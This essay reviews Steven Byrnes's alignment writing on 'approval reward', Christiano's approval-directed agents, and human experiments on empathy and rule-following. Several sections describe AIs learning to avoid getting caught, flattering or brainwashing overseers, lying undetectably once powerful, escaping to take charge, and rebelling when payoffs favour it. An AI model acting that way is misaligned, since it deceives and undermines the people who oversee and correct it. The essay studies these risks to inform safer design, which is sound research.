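Keeping the button secret doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot follows a rule 100 times and the programmer notices 30 of them. Following the rule was rewarded 30% of the time, but being noticed following it was rewarded every time. A learner whose desires track whatever predicts reward will come to want to be noticed. It can also get more reward by drawing attention to its good behaviour than by behaving well more often. When nobody is looking, it loses no reward by breaking the rule and may save effort.

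Punishing an AI for breaking rules only teaches it not to get caught. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025; RL is reinforcement learning) that an AI has to break some rules to learn not to, and that nobody will catch every case. The AI could then learn "follow the rules unless no one will find out", even though "follow the rules" is simpler, because existing systems easily learn exceptions like this. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

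Traps don't solve the problem either, because an AI that falls for one learns to recognise traps. Byrnes points out that a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished several times still wants to leave. He has learned which escapes fail, but if a riot leaves the gate open and a bus is waiting outside, he will get on it.

Stopping the training before the AI learned such exceptions would not help either. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he is "pretty sure" that the wish not to get caught would come first, because people get annoyed as soon as they catch someone misleading them.

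### A reward that depends on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outside observer could in principle see, namely the agent's actions and the state of the world. The secret button is an example, as are nearly all reward functions in the AI literature. Approval reward in people also depends on what the person is thinking. When someone considers an unethical plan, thinking of a scrupulous friend they admire can make the plan unpleasant before they act.

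Byrnes explains the difference in *Perils* with a thought experiment about compassion. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a series of worse and worse secret bargains. By the tenth day, he can vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone ever to meet, and in return his spouse will get a small bubble tea. Byrnes would refuse because he would know what he had done, and thinking about it would hurt in the way that stubbing a toe hurts. An AI with a behaviorist reward would have no reason to refuse, since nothing that happens to the aliens would ever affect its reward.

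It is less obvious why people don't gradually get used to doing such things, since absent victims never complain. Byrnes proposes that the brain stops some of its learning when nobody is there. The predictor for "person here" updates only when innate detectors pick up a face or a voice. The rest of the time, it still responds to thoughts of people but doesn't change. Time alone therefore doesn't erase what a person has learned about people in company. Byrnes calls this an oversimplified part of the story. If it is right, there is less reason to worry that learned predictors would stop supporting the reward once an AI was alone. But the AI would keep only what it had learned in company, where the people present may have been easy to fool.

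A reward that depends on the AI's thoughts is not enough to make the AI safe. Curiosity is such a reward, and Byrnes thinks it makes an AI harder to align. When a reader asked whether his argument against behaviorist rewards also rules out any imperfect reward that depends on thoughts, he agreed that it rules out at least some of them. He claims only that an AI trained by reinforcement cannot be trustworthy without some reward of this kind. He admits that he has struggled to say exactly what makes the human version work.

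### Why deference seems natural to people

Many alignment theorists, including Byrnes, expect a powerful AI to protect its goals and resist correction. Most people find this strange, because the intelligent beings they know change their minds and usually back off when asked. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that approval reward accounts for much of the disagreement.

He first asks why an agent would want to have a particular desire. For an agent that simply wants something in the world, the main effect of wanting it is getting it. An AI that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting to, because otherwise it might stop before finding a cure. It will therefore resist any attempt to change that desire.

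Byrnes thinks people's wish to have particular desires comes mostly from approval reward. We want the desires that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds, and our own reward function in effect does read them, because it responds to our thoughts. This doesn't create much pressure to keep any particular goal. If the people you admire think well of someone who grows and reconsiders, you will be happy to find that you want different things at forty than you did at twenty. Some pressure remains, because approval reward also creates an ordinary desire to impress real people in future, which an agent would protect like any other goal. It also influences whom we admire, which can make our present values somewhat harder to change.

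Byrnes explains deference in a similar way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if we are trying to help some creatures and they really dislike our approach, normal people would say we should try something else. Byrnes agrees that normal people would say this, and thinks approval reward is the reason. An AI without anything like it might treat the creatures' objections as just another obstacle.

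Byrnes applies the same idea to long-term plans. He thinks someone saving for a car they will buy in three months is probably enjoying the plan already, by telling friends about it or imagining telling them, even if the saving itself seems unpleasant. People are so used to this that they become suspicious when a plan has no such immediate reward. When someone takes a well-paid job to give the money away, outsiders tend to assume that they really want the salary. More people give this way now than a decade ago, which Byrnes attributes to the growth of a community that admires it.

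Byrnes's largest example is institutions. If about 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to enforce them, they can keep the other 1% (roughly, sociopaths) under control. A society of AIs without that pride would need rules that worked even if every enforcer was looking for a chance to cheat. Byrnes thinks humans have never had such rules and won't invent them.

Most of the evidence for these explanations is that they fit together well. People may instead save for a car because they can picture driving it, and accept correction because they know they make mistakes. Byrnes hasn't ruled this out. His central claim, which needs less support, is that an agent whose reward depends on what admired people would think of its desires has a reason to let those desires change, unlike an agent that cares only about results.

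### Whether AI will have it anyway

Byrnes thinks that whether an AI will have approval reward depends on the kind of AI. Language models behave to some extent as though they had it, because they learned by imitating people who do. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or will break down as the models get more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to general intelligence. If an AI gets its abilities from reinforcement learning, he thinks it clearly won't have approval reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that. Even a faithful copy of the human version might work differently in an AI that doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, among humans.

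A clever AI might not develop the same motive by itself, even though being liked is useful. When a reader asked why evolution favoured approval reward over sociopathy, Byrnes answered that someone in a small band of hunter-gatherers does better if the others want him around. A perfect planner could get this benefit by acting likeable only when it helped him. But humans, especially young ones, plan badly and often can't be bothered, so those who also enjoy being liked for its own sake do better. A very capable AI would have less need to enjoy approval for its own sake. It would learn that approval is useful, and would stop seeking it once it had enough power to do without it.

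### Norms with no fixed content

Approval reward doesn't specify which norms to adopt. It can make people honest or ruthless, or lead them to become good at philosophy or skateboarding, depending on whom they admire. Some people care about a principle mainly because others do, and those others may care for the same reason, so a group can end up devoted to almost anything. A designer who gives an AI approval reward must therefore also decide whose approval counts, and the AI will pick up those people's prejudices as well as their decency.

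The AI might later prefer the approval of someone other than the people its designers chose. Byrnes notes that people whose friends disapprove of their interests sometimes drift away and find new friends who approve. One reader of *6 reasons*, who had been "pathologically selfless", reported replacing the judge they imagined with a type of fictional character they chose themselves. The reader then began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, and the deaths of people they loved hardly affected them any more. This is one person's account, but it is what we would expect from Byrnes's mechanism, and an AI able to edit itself could make the same change far more easily.

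The flexibility also makes the theory hard to test. Byrnes thinks that people who believe they are rebelling against all norms almost certainly got their norms from somewhere else, perhaps a film character or the general idea that authenticity is admirable. He may well be right, but if both conformity and rebellion count as signs of approval reward, neither is much evidence for or against the theory. A better test would be to change whom people admire and see whether their pride changes too.

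A commenter on *Perils* doubted that innate social instincts explain as much of morality as Byrnes thinks. The commenter argued that almost nobody objected to slavery before the 18th century, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. People later reasoned their way to wider principles, and after enough exposure some came to feel those principles viscerally. On this view, an AI could absorb much of morality from human culture.

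Byrnes's model leaves room for culture, since approval reward would make people care about whatever their culture admires. The disagreement is about whether exposure to a culture is enough without approval reward. Byrnes separates learning facts from acquiring desires. When someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, you don't start wanting anything new. Similarly, an AI could learn that people consider slavery wrong without coming to care about it. On Byrnes's account, the AI would care only if its reward function connected that knowledge to something it finds good or bad.

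### How punishment could get started

Another reader pointed out that the explanation of norm enforcement doesn't show how punishment begins. If people already know that someone who punishes liars must value honesty, then punishing a liar is a good way to win the approval of honest people. But if nobody had ever seen such a punishment, nobody would interpret it that way or expect approval for it, so it would never begin. Sympathy for victims could explain why people first punished harmful acts, but not why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

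Byrnes agreed that something was missing and proposed an explanation in two steps. In the first, conflict arises for reasons unrelated to norms. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Each time Beth argues for sushi, she makes Alice's evening a little worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy, and the friend–enemy parameter turns negative. Alice then gets angry and enjoys punishing Beth.

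In the second step, everyone notices that people get angry at behavior they dislike, and starts to infer people's values from their anger. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol cares about honesty too. Carol expects this, so the idea of getting angry at Ella appeals to her. She may work herself up into real anger or just act angry.

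The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes can explain how the friend–enemy parameter changes, which he admits he hasn't worked out in detail. The reply is also awkward for AI, because the first step depends on hostility and Byrnes would prefer to fix the parameter so that an AI never sees anyone as an enemy. Such an AI could still learn the second step from people, who already treat punishment as a sign of what someone values. It would then enforce norms because doing so impresses the people it admires. But it would never have felt the resentment that started the practice, so a society of only such AIs might never invent it.

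### Pride and the pursuit of status

Approval reward can sound like a new name for the old theory that humans mostly act to maximise their future prestige. Byrnes says in the *Notes* that many people in his circles believe this, and he cites Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Elephant in the Brain*. According to the theory, people who don't feel that they are seeking status are deceiving themselves, because self-deception helps them get it.

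Byrnes accepts that status is sometimes a very strong motive, but he doubts that evolution could have built in either the goal or the self-deception. "Status" is far too abstract for the innate circuits to detect. He compares the self-deception theory to asking a programmer to edit an image classifier's training code so that the classifier ends up confused only about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres, which no edit could do.

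In everyday cases, the two theories make nearly the same predictions. According to the status theory, you bring Zoe good news because you want her to think more highly of you. Byrnes thinks you want her to be happy when you tell her, and that her higher opinion is a bonus. He calls this a minor dispute, because you bring her the news either way.

The difference matters more for pride. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026; IDA is one of Christiano's proposals for training AI), Byrnes describes a person whose imagined idol judges each plan as the person considers it. Unlike a status-seeker, who considers how much admiration a plan will eventually bring, a proud person considers what the idol would think of the plan now. The idol may be dead or a cartoon character, and so unable to admire anyone. Byrnes says that people sometimes act on such pride even when they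 are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it. One reader replied that the philosophers and strategists they could think of seemed to work mainly for the approval of living people. Byrnes answered that even if only a few people sometimes act this way, that shows a brain can do it, and he can try to find out how.

Byrnes expects approval reward to make an AI want future admiration and also take pride in acting well. Wanting future admiration is an outcome desire, and a superintelligence could satisfy it by brainwashing people into adoring it. Pride in acting well is a conduct desire, which gives the AI a reason to reject that plan. Byrnes doesn't know how to set the balance between the two.

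## Getting honesty instead of flattery from an approval reward

Suppose you ask an AI for a plan to keep more powerful AIs under control, and the AI wants you to be pleased with its answer. If it wants your approval soon, it will flatter you by writing whatever plan you would find most convincing. Chatbots already show a mild form of this flattery. Byrnes points out in the *Notes* that bad plans often convince people. Experts on AI alignment disagree with one another, so many of them must believe in something that won't work. If the AI wants your approval eventually, Byrnes expects worse manipulation, because the surest way to please you may be to take over the world and brainwash you.

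Giving the AI a picture of itself as a kind assistant doesn't help much. Most people don't think it's kind to keep arguing after someone has offered to agree to disagree, so Byrnes expects an AI with that idea of kindness to give way even when the other person is making a serious mistake.

### Scoring the plan instead of the outcome

One possible fix is to change when the human's verdict counts. Abram Demski reaches this idea in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) by considering wireheading, which is when an agent tampers with whatever scores it. An agent that tries to maximise its future score has a reason to rewrite the scoring rule so that it returns enormous numbers. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The solution is for the agent to score every plan with its current rule, which gives no points for rewriting the rule. People often reason this way too. A mother who wants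 her children to be well would refuse a pill that made her falsely believe they were, because she judges the pill by what she wants today.

The hard problem of wireheading begins when the rule depends on somebody's opinion, such as how much a man called Hugh likes the results. The agent no longer gains by rewriting the rule, but it does gain by deceiving Hugh. The solution is similar to the earlier one. The agent scores each plan by what Hugh would say about it now, not by what he will say once it has worked. It rejects a plan to brainwash Hugh because he would be horrified to hear of it today, even though he would be delighted afterwards.

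Demski takes this solution from Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, which imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to actually rate anything.

The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests several ways to improve Arthur's decisions. The hypothetical Hugh can have hours, computers and assistants to help him think about a decision that Arthur makes in an instant. Hugh can judge small steps, such as which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move. Each agent could also help Hugh oversee a more powerful successor.

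In return, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and would rate actions carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly too, and someone soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would instead have a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings well, though. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would give, say, −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9 and Arthur takes the detour. Ratings can discourage honesty in a similar way. An overseer who gives full marks for a right answer and nothing for any other encourages guessing,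 because "I don't know" earns nothing.

Arthur might also search for actions that Hugh would rate highly by mistake. Christiano would let Hugh's approval govern the search as well, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his mistakes. But Christiano isn't sure that an intelligent agent can work this way at every level, without pursuing goals internally, and he calls this probably the most important question to follow up.

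### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes thinks the training methods that Christiano developed to build such agents would never produce a very powerful AI. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he tries to keep the idea without those methods. The main obstacle is that no human could judge enough plans. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AI doing important work would need billions or trillions of verdicts. The AI therefore needs a learned stand-in for the human, and Byrnes thinks that people who act out of pride already have one.

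Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in being honest. He claims that behind this pride there is at least one person, whom he calls Hugh, whom Alex greatly admires and who values honesty. (The real Hugh may be a liar, as long as Alex believes he values honesty.) Alex would love Hugh's approval, and a few words of praise from him might change Alex's life. Suppose Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and was sure of getting away with it. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but Alex has to think about the plan before he can carry it out, and he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad immediately, which counts against it.

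Some invented scores show the difference:

| Alex's plan | The real Hugh's verdict later | The imagined Hugh's verdict now |
|---|---|---|
| Trick Hugh into thinking him honest | +10 | −8 |
| Be honest | +6 | +5 |

If Alex maximises the later verdict, he deceives Hugh, because deception scores 10 and honesty scores 6. If he goes by the imagined Hugh's verdict on the plan, he is honest, because honesty scores 5 and deception scores −8. Alex knows the same things and is equally good at lying in both cases.

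A real person wants both kinds of approval, and Byrnes grants that Alex might go through with the trick if other considerations outweigh his pride. Suppose Alex weights the later verdict by w and the present one by 1 − w. Deception then scores 18w − 8 and honesty scores w + 5, so he lies only if w is above 13/17, or about 76%. But if Alex were a superintelligence, he could make Hugh adore him more than anyone has ever adored anybody. If the later verdict on that plan is +1,000 and the other scores stay the same, he manipulates Hugh once w exceeds about 1.3%. The threshold stays high only if the imagined Hugh's disgust grows along with what Alex can do to the real one.

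### An imagined judge can be wrong

From the start, Demski saw two difficulties with approval-directed agents. People have to be able to trust the agent's learned model of the human's judgment, and the agent has to compete with others that plan ahead without seeking anyone's approval.

Another of Demski's examples shows why trust is hard to establish. A system could be taught to build bridges with examples that people have labelled. The idea that "a bridge" means "whatever these people labelled as a bridge" would fit those examples at least as well as the intended idea. More examples can't rule it out, because people would have to label the same thing both as a bridge and as not a bridge. An AI that learns about honesty from Hugh's reactions could likewise learn "whatever Hugh took for honesty". Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds where no one is labelling anything. For instance,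 someone could ask Hugh what he thinks of a lie that nobody ever discovers. This requires explaining the AI's ideas in terms that people understand, which is itself a large unsolved problem.

The imagined Hugh may also not understand the plan he is judging. Byrnes pictures an AI that is trying to invent nanotechnology and must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. Hugh has no idea what this means, so his imagined opinion of the plan is useless. One reader proposed rewarding the AI for explaining itself until the imagined Hugh understands. If no explanation works, the idea may be nonsense, in which case Hugh would be right to reject it.

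Byrnes says that, in people at least, the imagined judge doesn't need to understand the work. A physicist might take pride in behaving as Jesus would have wished, and this might affect how she does her research on string theory, even though Jesus never evaluated a theory of physics. The judge she imagines evaluates only her conduct. This partly answers Demski's worry about competing, because the AI can plan as cleverly as it likes so long as it doesn't lie. It works less well when honesty depends on the details, since it may take a physicist to tell whether a summary of an experiment is misleading.

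Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, was the reader who doubted that anyone does philosophy for the sake of imagined approval. He also raised a harder problem, which is that no feedback corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. The real Hugh can object when Alex does something foolish, but Alex supplies everything the imagined Hugh knows. Over the years, Alex might come to imagine a Hugh who tolerates white lies.

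Byrnes didn't solve this. He replied that his essay contains no plan for alignment, and that he studies such cases to learn how motivation works, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird. Christiano's essay contains a partial answer. He thinks Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when confident but wrong. He would also keep the hypothetical Hugh close to the real one by giving him only a few hours to think, because someone who reflected for ages might stop caring about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation.

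Consulting the real Hugh helps only if Arthur doesn't manipulate his answers. As long as the Hugh that Arthur imagines is roughly accurate, he disapproves of manipulating the real Hugh, who can then correct smaller errors. Once the imagined Hugh is badly wrong, nothing stops Arthur from manipulating the conversation meant to correct the error. The designers therefore need a good judge from the start, and Byrnes has not worked out whether they should then keep updating it from new labels.

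Dai also suspected that the human example proves less than it seems to. He asked whether people like John von Neumann and Terence Tao go into mathematics because others can check their work there, whereas work in philosophy or long-term strategy is much harder to check. If so, the desire for approval leads even brilliant people to choose work their judges can follow, and an AI with the same motive might neglect the questions on which people most need its help. Byrnes thinks that praise is part of the explanation but that people who think about numbers all day mostly do so because they enjoy it.

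### Replacing the judge

An agent could also switch to a different imagined judge. The formerly "pathologically selfless" reader described earlier did this and began to feel proud of acting in their own interest. They reported this in a comment on *6 reasons*, in a discussion of whether an AI could game its approval reward. Another reader had observed that humans can't easily edit their own minds or fool other people for long (fake billionaires, for example, usually get found out), but that an advanced AI might be able to do both. Byrnes answered that he has "strong concerns" that approval reward won't work in such an AI, though he has no proof that it can't.

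The logic of the Alex example offers some protection. Replacing Hugh is itself a plan, and Alex has to consider it while the old Hugh is still the judge. An imagined Hugh who cares about honesty should object to being replaced by someone more lenient. Christiano relies on the same principle when he says that Hugh can keep Arthur approval-directed by disapproving of any change to how Arthur makes decisions. This protection evidently didn't work for the reader, whose earlier judge would presumably have disliked the result, possibly because people often change idols by drifting towards new friends, without ever considering the change as a plan.

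For an AI, the new friends might be other AIs. One reader of *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* imagined many copies of a system coming to want each other's approval instead of human approval, after which the whole group's values could drift. The copies might spend far more time talking to each other than to people, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

### When the agent can't get caught

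Alex was sure his trick would work, but he had grown up among people who could catch him. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether pride would survive in an AI so powerful that nobody could ever catch it, and he wrote the argument in the *Notes* as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist begins with the theory that people act to maximise their future prestige, a motive that would lead a superintelligence to brainwash people into admiring it. The pessimist's second example is Byrnes himself, who considers himself more scrupulous about honesty than most people. When he feels tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies so unlikely to be discovered that the thought of getting caught would hardly make sense, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, approval reward produces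 cooperation among people of similar power who can shame one another, but it cannot make a superintelligence nice to humans.

The optimist replies that people can also care how they would look to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist mentions people who write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, which the optimist says is very uncommon. The pessimist then argues that imaginary approval must be supplemented with real approval, because people start to think and behave badly when they are alone for too long or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. If people do need occasional contact with others who might catch them, engineers could look for the mechanism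 responsible and adjust it in an AI. The pessimist doubts this would work, because a judge that is never corrected will go out of date.

The optimist's best argument comes from Byrnes's own honesty. He dreads being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind it. Yet when he is confident that he's right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, though he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more than being caught in the lie. He seems instead to fear failing to be honest and correct, the qualities he takes pride in. One reader wasn't fully persuaded, and suggested that confidence in being right may include a faint expectation that everyone else will eventually agree.

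The optimist also warns against confusing this with caution. A ruthless AI that is only afraid of getting caught would wait for its chance. Byrnes concludes that motives like pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

He is a little less hopeful about people. He thinks approval reward clearly gives someone some reason to follow a norm even when nobody will ever find out, at least in the short term, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they got caught. Knowing that discovery is impossible doesn't remove the feeling at once, just as someone sitting on a box with a giant spider inside doesn't immediately calm down because they know the box is sealed. But the effect may be very small, and he expects people to break norms when they are confident of getting away with it.

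Experiments suggest the effect is not always small. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the baseline experiments, 55–70% of people obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them something, although they were anonymous and alone and breaking it would have hurt no one. This counts against the view that people behave well only when someone might catch them, though the other 30–45% did break the rule. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the participants had spent their lives among people who could catch them, and a short anonymous experiment doesn't give that training time to wear off.

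Power can also spoil the feedback an agent gets. Byrnes gives two reasons why powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers. They can choose their company, and flatterers are pleasant to have around. Other people also start to flatter when they are near someone powerful, because approval reward makes everyone care most about impressing someone important. Byrnes thinks of himself as unusually frank, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong pull to please and impress them immediately.

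An AI could end up either giving flattery or receiving it. If it greatly admires its supervisor, it is like an employee who can't bring himself to give his boss bad news. If it becomes more powerful than its supervisors, they may hesitate to criticise it, and it could choose to spend its time with whichever humans or AIs praised it most. Making the AI want approval more strongly would worsen both problems.

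### Two routes to an honest character

Byrnes's hope therefore depends on how the AI comes to take pride in honesty. On the person-first route, it admires Hugh, Hugh values honesty, and it learns to value honesty too. The designers can choose Hugh, which is an advantage over human parents, who can't choose their teenagers' idols. But the designers can't choose which of Hugh's preferences the AI will pick up. As with the secret reward button, Byrnes expects the AI to learn whatever most reliably brings the reward, which here means making a good impression on Hugh, by lying and cheating if necessary. The imagined Hugh would not help, because he would be a Hugh who enjoys flattery.

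On the desire-first route, the AI starts by liking something for reasons unrelated to people. Byrnes would have it dislike confusion and delight in understanding things. This alone doesn't help with safety, since any agent with goals has a reason to avoid confusion. But when the AI meets people who clear things up, their explanations excite it, so it comes to admire them and to take pride in being the sort of AI they would admire. It then wants to explain things clearly and truthfully to others, a desire that a love of understanding alone would not have produced.

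This route discourages flattery because the AI admires people who care about getting things right. A compliment that hides a mistake might please the listener, but it would embarrass the AI in front of its imagined idols. Byrnes thinks he developed his own scruples about honesty this way, along with his urge to tell everyone what he has figured out. He suspects that pride in compassion develops similarly, with everyone learning that compassionate people are good to have around, then coming to admire compassion and take pride in showing it.

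Byrnes wants to keep some role for real approval. The AI is supposed to share its insights with actual people, so they have to matter to it. He thinks that wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones, such as sycophancy, but he has no method for balancing them.

The desire-first route has gaps, and Byrnes says he is "still a bit hazy" about parts of the mechanism. One version depends on the AI attributing its own enthusiasms to other people, as the boy with the videogame did. Byrnes thinks this habit comes from cross-talk between thoughts. If it comes from a false belief instead, a clever AI's pride in sharing knowledge might not last. The route also makes honesty a by-product of curiosity, but many people who love understanding things still lie to their colleagues.

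Byrnes admits he may like the idea because it would produce an AI with a temperament like his. He says that if he knew everything about algorithms and nothing about humans, he would never propose it, because it seems a crazy and convoluted way to make an AI tell the truth. His pessimistic side finds it terrifying to trust such a contraption through new technology, self-modification and huge imbalances of power. His optimistic side is encouraged that the human example led to an idea nobody would otherwise have thought of, and hopes it is a special case of something simpler.

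*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues instead that motives such as honesty need not closely resemble human ones, as long as together they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. If so, Byrnes's route could be one of many, and perhaps not the best. The essay also concedes that an AI with some long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its principles happen to allow.

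### An AI that argues back

Byrnes would use the desire-first route to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but change nothing, and it would work out what humanity should do about advanced AI and tell people its findings. He imagines it doing his job much better and perhaps 100 times faster. He designed it for a scenario in which one group has already built brain-like AI, others are at most a year or two behind, and one of them may soon build a superintelligence that nobody can control. He currently prefers this plan to the others, though he hates it and expects it to fail.

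The nerdy AI would not let you agree to disagree about something important. That would make it tiresome, but Byrnes thinks people need this from an adviser on questions where they are probably wrong. He also thinks people would accept such an AI fairly readily, because it would only be talking and its temperament would be within the human range, though at the nerdier end.

He lists several ways in which it could fail:

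- It might be wrong, or simply stumped. People with this temperament disagree with one another constantly. Byrnes hopes that engineers could give the AI a stronger love of truth than any human has, along with more ability to find it.
- It might be right and nobody would listen. He thinks that protecting the world may require something drastic and unpopular, which people will be very keen not to believe. A record of good forecasts or mathematical results would help the AI's credibility. Great powers of persuasion would help too, but they would be just as effective if the AI were wrong or dishonest.
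- It might leave out things that people care about when it describes their options. Byrnes hopes that human-like social drives would make this less likely.
- It might need to do dangerous research to find out what a hostile AI could do. He would have it explain this and let people decide.
- It might care about the future so much that it escaped and took charge, or so little that it worked on the wrong questions. Byrnes tentatively believes in a happy medium, since some people seem to have found it.
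- The training might fail, leaving an AI that tells people what they want to hear or schemes against them.

An AI that wanted to seem like a fearless truth-teller would still be flattering people, and this would be hard to detect. It would disagree with them as an honest AI does, but choose points on which they enjoy being contradicted. A designer would need to check whether it kept disagreeing when doing so made people think less of it and it had nothing to gain later.

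Another reader wondered how the AI would choose what to disagree about. The reader suspected that people choose through a half-conscious calculation about status, and that an AI without that motive would need some other long-term goal. Byrnes agreed that it should have long-term goals, as long as it also enjoyed figuring things out and had principles that it took pride in. Long-term goals complicate the proposal, because an AI that cares how the future goes has a reason to mislead people whenever it thinks they would then make a better decision, and its pride in honesty would have to outweigh that reason every time.

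A third reader of the *Notes* thought all this was unnecessary and recommended William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley's proposal to make AIs risk-averse. Such an AI would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could pay it to help them. Byrnes doubted that they could pay it to be honest. If they reward advice for sounding good, the AI will give advice that sounds good, whether or not it is honest. A threat to punish the AI if its plan fails to stop a rogue superintelligence is empty, because everyone will be dead by then.

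He illustrated the point with an AI that has three options. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of getting everything it wants and a 50% chance of disaster. It can give flattering advice and collect a certain $500, then face disaster soon afterwards when the plan fails. Or it can give honest advice, which brings the $500 and a safe future if people accept it, but disaster if they don't. Unless people accept honest advice more than half the time, the AI does better by rebelling. Making it care more about the certain $500 discourages rebellion but also makes flattery more attractive.

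The reader answered that people could agree in advance to defer to the AI, so that they would almost always accept honest advice. Byrnes replied that an AI whose plans people approve without understanding them can walk out and take what it wants without having to rebel. His own proposal has part of the same problem, since people may still ignore a truthful AI. But it doesn't depend on rewarding the AI for telling the truth, because an AI that takes pride in honesty would want to be honest whether or not anyone accepted its advice.

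## What experiments on people show about the two motives

Byrnes starts from human nature, so his case depends on whether people have two separate motives, one for how others fare and one for what others think. Everyday kindness can't show whether they do, because an act like driving a friend to hospital improves both her day and her opinion of you. Psychologists and economists have tried to separate the two motives by letting people easily get away from someone who is suffering, or by hiding from the recipient that anyone had a choice.

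### Leaving Elaine to her shocks

Daniel Batson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on concern for others in 1981. Each of 44 women, all psychology students, watched someone called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and become upset. (Elaine was an actress on videotape.) The experimenters then asked whether the student would take her place. Half the students could leave after two rounds of shocks if they refused, while the other half would have to go on watching. Batson's group also varied how close the students felt to Elaine, by showing them a questionnaire in which her values and interests looked either very like their own or very unlike them. These were the shares who offered to swap:

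| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

A student who only wanted to stop feeling bad could do so by leaving. Among those who could leave, 18% offered to take the shocks when Elaine seemed different from them, compared with 91% when she seemed similar. There were only 11 students in each group, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Batson concluded that feeling for someone can produce a real wish for that person to be better off.

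Robert Cialdini and colleagues disputed this reading for years. They first proposed that watching Elaine makes people sad, and that people help her to cheer themselves up, which they couldn't do by leaving. Later they argued that people who feel close to someone see part of themselves in that person, so helping is partly self-interest.

A designer doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. Sympathy reward is by definition a good or bad signal in the helper, and on Byrnes's account it can still teach the helper to want Elaine to be all right. The designer does need to know whether walking out relieves the helper as much as helping does. For students who felt close to Elaine it evidently didn't, presumably because they expected to go on thinking about her. But they chose within minutes of seeing her, so the results don't show whether their concern would have faded in a week.

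The students might also have wanted to impress the experimenter. Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested this in 1986 by asking students to keep a lonely woman company. They told some students that nobody, not even the woman, would find out if they declined. Even then, students encouraged to imagine her feelings volunteered more than the rest.

More recent work suggests that a mere echo of someone's pain doesn't produce this concern. In *Subliminal perception of others’ physical pain induces personal distress* (2023), researchers flashed scenes of people in pain too briefly for viewers to notice. The viewers responded with fear, which usually comes with an urge to get away. Byrnes's circuit adds the "person here" signal and the friend–enemy parameter to such an echo before any reward arrives. If he is right to add them, a designer who built only the echo might get an AI that tries to get away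 from people in pain.

### Choosing not to feel

Batson's students had no choice about meeting Elaine, but in ordinary life people can often decide beforehand whether to think about someone's feelings. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) measured how often they decline. In each round, participants chose between two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a stranger. With one deck, they were told to share the person's feelings and describe them. With the other, they were told to stay detached and describe something external, such as age and gender. Nobody asked them for money or help. Across 11 studies with 1,204 online participants, people chose to share the feelings about 36% of the time, and they became a little less willing with every round.

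People seem to have avoided sharing feelings because they disliked the effort. They rated it as more effortful, and they would have given up about 39 cents of a hypothetical $2 to avoid it. Sympathy reward should also produce avoidance, since thinking about suffering is unpleasant, but in the three studies that compared emotions, people avoided happy faces about as much as sad or angry ones. In Byrnes's model, a happy face should be mildly attractive unless it belongs to an enemy.

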